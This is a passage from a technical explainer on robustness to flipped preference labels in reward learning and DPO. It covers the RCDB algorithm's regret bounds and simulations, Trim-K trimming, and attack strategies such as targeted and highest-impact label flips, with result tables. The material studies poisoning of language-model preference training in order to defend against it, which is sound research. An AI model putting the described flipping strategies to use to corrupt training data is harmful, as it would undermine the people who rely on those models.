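Suppose β is 2. One pair has estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and an uncertainty of 0.1, which gives it a score of 2.1. A less familiar pair has estimated rewards of only 0.8 and 0.6, but its uncertainty of 0.4 raises its score to 2.2. RCDB therefore selects the less familiar pair for labeling. With α at 0.2, it then gives the label half the usual weight because the pair's uncertainty is high.

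### Why the cost is d√T + dC

Di and colleagues proved that RCDB's regret is at most of order d√T + dC, ignoring logarithms and a constant that depends on the widest reward gaps. With five features (d), 10,000 questions (T) and 100 false answers (C), each term is 500. Doubling the number of false answers raises the second term to 1,000 and does not change the first. An older bound for ordinary bandits with features has a term of dC√T, which would be 50,000 here.

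The proof starts from the selection rule. If RCDB passes over the best response, the pair it picked must have scored at least as highly, and this limits the regret on that question to 2βu. The rest of the proof adds up the uncertainties, with β of order √d:

1. On questions whose answers get full trust, each answer adds information and lowers later uncertainty. The uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT), so these questions contribute regret of order d√T.
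2. On questions whose answers get reduced trust, w equals α/u, so u equals wu²/α. The sum of wu² never exceeds about d, apart from a logarithm. These questions therefore contribute about βd/α, which is of order dC.

No algorithm can do substantially better. To show that the dC term is unavoidable, Di and colleagues describe a set of d options in which one is best and the others are equally good. Whenever the learner asks about the best option, the adversary replaces the answer with a coin flip, up to C times. After dC/4 questions, at least half of the options have appeared fewer than C times. If the best option is among them, every answer so far has been a coin flip, so the answers give no information about which option is best. By then the learner's regret is of order dC.

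The constant left out above is 1/κ, where κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) on any pair. It can be large. If reward gaps can reach 4, for example, it is about 57. A second algorithm, RCDB-S, removes this factor from the √T term by using each pair's value of p(1 − p). The factor stays in the term for false answers because a strong adversary can save its false answers for pairs where p is near 0 or 1. Honest answers on those pairs carry little information, so many are needed to offset each false one.

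### RCDB in simulations

Di and colleagues simulated 2,000 questions about 32 options with five features and averaged the results over ten runs. The adversary could reverse 45 answers, or about 2%. It tried four strategies: reversing the first 45 answers, reversing answers at random, reversing only answers that favoured the better option, and making one mediocre option win all its comparisons until the 45 reversals ran out.

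RCDB had lower regret than three other algorithms under all four strategies. One of those algorithms, MaxPairUCB, chooses pairs by the same rule but gives every label full weight, so the difference in regret between the two shows the benefit of the trust weights. Reversing only correct answers was especially damaging, because the adversary didn't waste its budget on honest answers that already favoured the worse option.

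In another test, the adversary reversed between 20 and 200 answers at the start of the run. Regret rose roughly linearly with the number of false answers, as the theory predicts, and RCDB's regret stayed lower than the other algorithms'.

These conditions suited RCDB because the true rewards were exactly a weighted sum of the features and the algorithm knew how many answers the adversary would reverse. But Di and colleagues tuned the other algorithms separately for each kind of attack, while RCDB's threshold depended only on C.

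### When nobody knows how many answers are false

An engineer running a real system has to guess C, so Di and colleagues set α for an assumed tolerance, C̄. If there are no more than C̄ false answers, regret is at most of order d√T + dC̄. The bound depends on C̄ rather than the actual number of false answers, so a higher tolerance weakens the guarantee even if everyone is honest.

If more than C̄ answers are false, the only remaining guarantee is that regret grows at most linearly in T, which is also true of choosing responses at random. The damage probably increases gradually beyond C̄, since each extra false answer still moves the estimate by at most α.

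A tolerance of √T is a natural choice, because dC̄ is then no larger than the d√T regret that the learner would have anyway. It is also about the largest tolerance possible for an algorithm with near-optimal regret when there is no attack. Di and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues (2022) that such an algorithm cannot keep its regret sublinear once a strong adversary's flips reach the order of √T. RCDB with a tolerance of √T reaches this limit, though the exact threshold depends on constants and logarithms.

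As T grows, √T becomes a smaller share of all answers. It allows 100 false answers out of 10,000 (1%), but only 1,000 out of a million (0.1%). If a fixed share of annotators lie, C grows in proportion to T, and so does the dC term. The learner's average regret then stops falling at some point, even if the engineer knows C exactly.

These limits apply to strong adversaries, which see the pair before deciding whether to lie, so an engineer facing one has to guess C, the number of lies. Versatile-DB needs no estimate of C because its adversary has to commit before the learner picks a pair. Di and colleagues also mention a general way to adapt algorithms to an unknown C, but it too works only against weak adversaries.

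One way to estimate C better is to limit how many questions each person answers. If nobody answers more than 20 and at most three annotators are dishonest, C is at most 60. The limit wouldn't stop one person from answering more questions through multiple accounts.

### Removing the labels that could do the most damage

When the dataset has already been collected, the learner can examine all the pairs before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (October 2026) uses this to limit the damage from flipped labels. Its main theory covers DPO on a model that scores responses with a weighted sum of features.

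In such a model, reversing a label changes the resulting step by x, whatever the model currently predicts. In the toy chatbot example, the step went from 0.45x to −0.55x. The maximum effect of a flip is therefore proportional to the length of the feature difference, and the learner can calculate it for every pair before training.

This score, called the flip impact, doesn't depend on the label, so an attacker who only flips labels can't change a pair's rank. The learner also doesn't have to judge which labels look wrong. RIME's loss threshold, by contrast, didn't filter out false labels on near-ties.

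Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest flip impact, where K is the assumed number of false labels. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight:

e^(−(K + 1 − rank)/τ)

In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000. The top-ranked pair kept 9% of its weight, the pair ranked 34,000th kept about half, and pairs ranked below the cutoff kept all of theirs.

### Lost clean data and surviving flips

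Trim-K can end up away from the result of clean training for two reasons. It discards honest labels along with false ones, and some false labels may remain among the pairs it keeps. The theory bounds the two effects separately. Write N for the number of pairs, S for the sum of the K highest flip impacts, and s for the highest flip impact among the pairs that remain. The average gradient then shifts by at most

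(Ks + S)/N from lost clean data

Ks/(N − K) from surviving flips

Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs may be false. The 100 highest flip impacts average 1.5, and the next highest is 0.8. Lost data can shift the gradient by up to 0.23, and surviving flips can shift it by up to 0.09.

These bounds can't show that trimming helps. Without any defence, 100 flips could shift the gradient by at most S/N, or 0.15, which is less than the 0.32 for Trim-K. The undefended bound is smaller for any dataset, because S/N is already part of the bound on lost data. Trimming helps if the pairs it removes would have taught the model much the same as the rest, so that the actual effect of losing them is far below its bound. Experiments are needed to test whether this is the case.

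### How Trim-K did in tests

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs of Reddit comments, with features from a frozen language model. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained with DPO on clean labels, where zero means the two policies are the same.

One attack flipped the labels with the highest flip impact, and another chose flips to pull the model towards a particular target. Some versions of the methods also included a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. In the column with no flips, each method assumed all the labels were honest. WDPO is an existing method designed for shifts in the data rather than for deliberately false labels.

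| Method | No flips | Random flips | Highest-impact flips | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

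When the attacker flipped the highest-impact labels, Trim-K cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack was the best case for the defence, because Trim-K removed exactly the pairs that the attacker had flipped. The remaining divergence came from the lost data, since removing the same pairs from a clean dataset also produced a divergence of 0.018.

Under the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defence at all, with a divergence of 0.335 compared with 0.289. It removed only 42% of the flipped pairs, so it discarded a lot of honest labels and left most of the attack in place. The penalty alone reduced the divergence to 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO did slightly better than either, but like the penalty, it moved the policy away from the clean result when nobody had lied. Robust DPO, which is designed for random flips, did worst of all.

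The defences seemed less useful against smaller attacks. With 5% targeted flips in 6,000 Reddit pairs, plain DPO diverged by 0.015 and Trim-K with the penalty by 0.030, so the defence may do more harm than the attack if an engineer expects only a few false labels. At 20% and 30% flips, the penalised versions clearly beat plain DPO on these pairs and on two sets of chatbot preferences.

Choosing K is also hard. In another test, 20% of the labels were false, and the researchers picked K by comparing the results with the clean policy, which a real defender wouldn't have. For the two versions without a penalty, the best K was zero, meaning no trimming, in 16 of 18 cases. With the penalty, Trim-K beat plain DPO at every K they tried, from zero to 32% of the data.

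The theory doesn't extend directly to neural networks, where the effect of a flip changes as the model learns. In a small neural network with 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty had a divergence of 0.115, compared with 0.141 for the penalty alone. Recalculating the flip impacts every 500 steps lowered it to 0.106. None of these results measure response quality, and a policy could differ from the clean one and still be equally good.

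### Robust learning discounts the labels that active querying seeks

RCDB and Trim-K both reduce the influence of labels that could change the model a lot, but many acquisition rules request exactly those labels. This conflict is inferred from the formulas, and neither paper reports it.

This is easiest to see in D-optimal design. In the earlier example, the learner had 10 units of information on accuracy and 1 on brevity, and a brevity question raised the determinant from 10 to 20. With RCDB's trust weights and an α of 0.2, the same question raises the determinant only to 12, and an accuracy question raises it to about 10.6 instead of 11. The brevity question is still better, but by much less, so choosing questions carefully saves fewer labels.

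RCDB's discount is temporary because uncertainty falls as the learner collects more answers about brevity, and it then gives new answers on the subject full weight. Trim-K's discount is permanent, since flip impact depends only on the pair. A pair with a very large feature difference stays on the list for removal even if a thousand similar pairs support its label. If an active learner had spent its budget on such pairs, Trim-K would remove many of its most informative labels after people had been paid to provide them.

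One of the control experiments for Trim-K supports this concern. When all the labels were honest, removing the highest-impact pairs moved the policy further from the clean result than removing the same number of other pairs at random. The same happened when labels were flipped at random. High-impact labels seem to be more useful than average when they are true.

Di and colleagues' simulations come close to testing an attack on active querying itself. They compared RCDB with several algorithms, including MaxInP, which identifies the options that could still be the best and asks about the pair whose reward gap is most uncertain. This resembles the acquisition rules used for reward models. MaxInP had higher regret than RCDB under every attack. But none of the algorithms chose its questions at random, so the results can't show whether choosing informative questions made the attacks more harmful.

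Asking several people about the same unfamiliar pair would ease the conflict. With an α of 0.2, five answers to the brevity question have a combined weight of about 1.2, slightly more than one fully trusted answer, and a single liar among the five controls only about a fifth of that weight. The five people have to be independent, though. RCDB doesn't record who gave each answer, so five lies from one person would count as much as lies from five different people.
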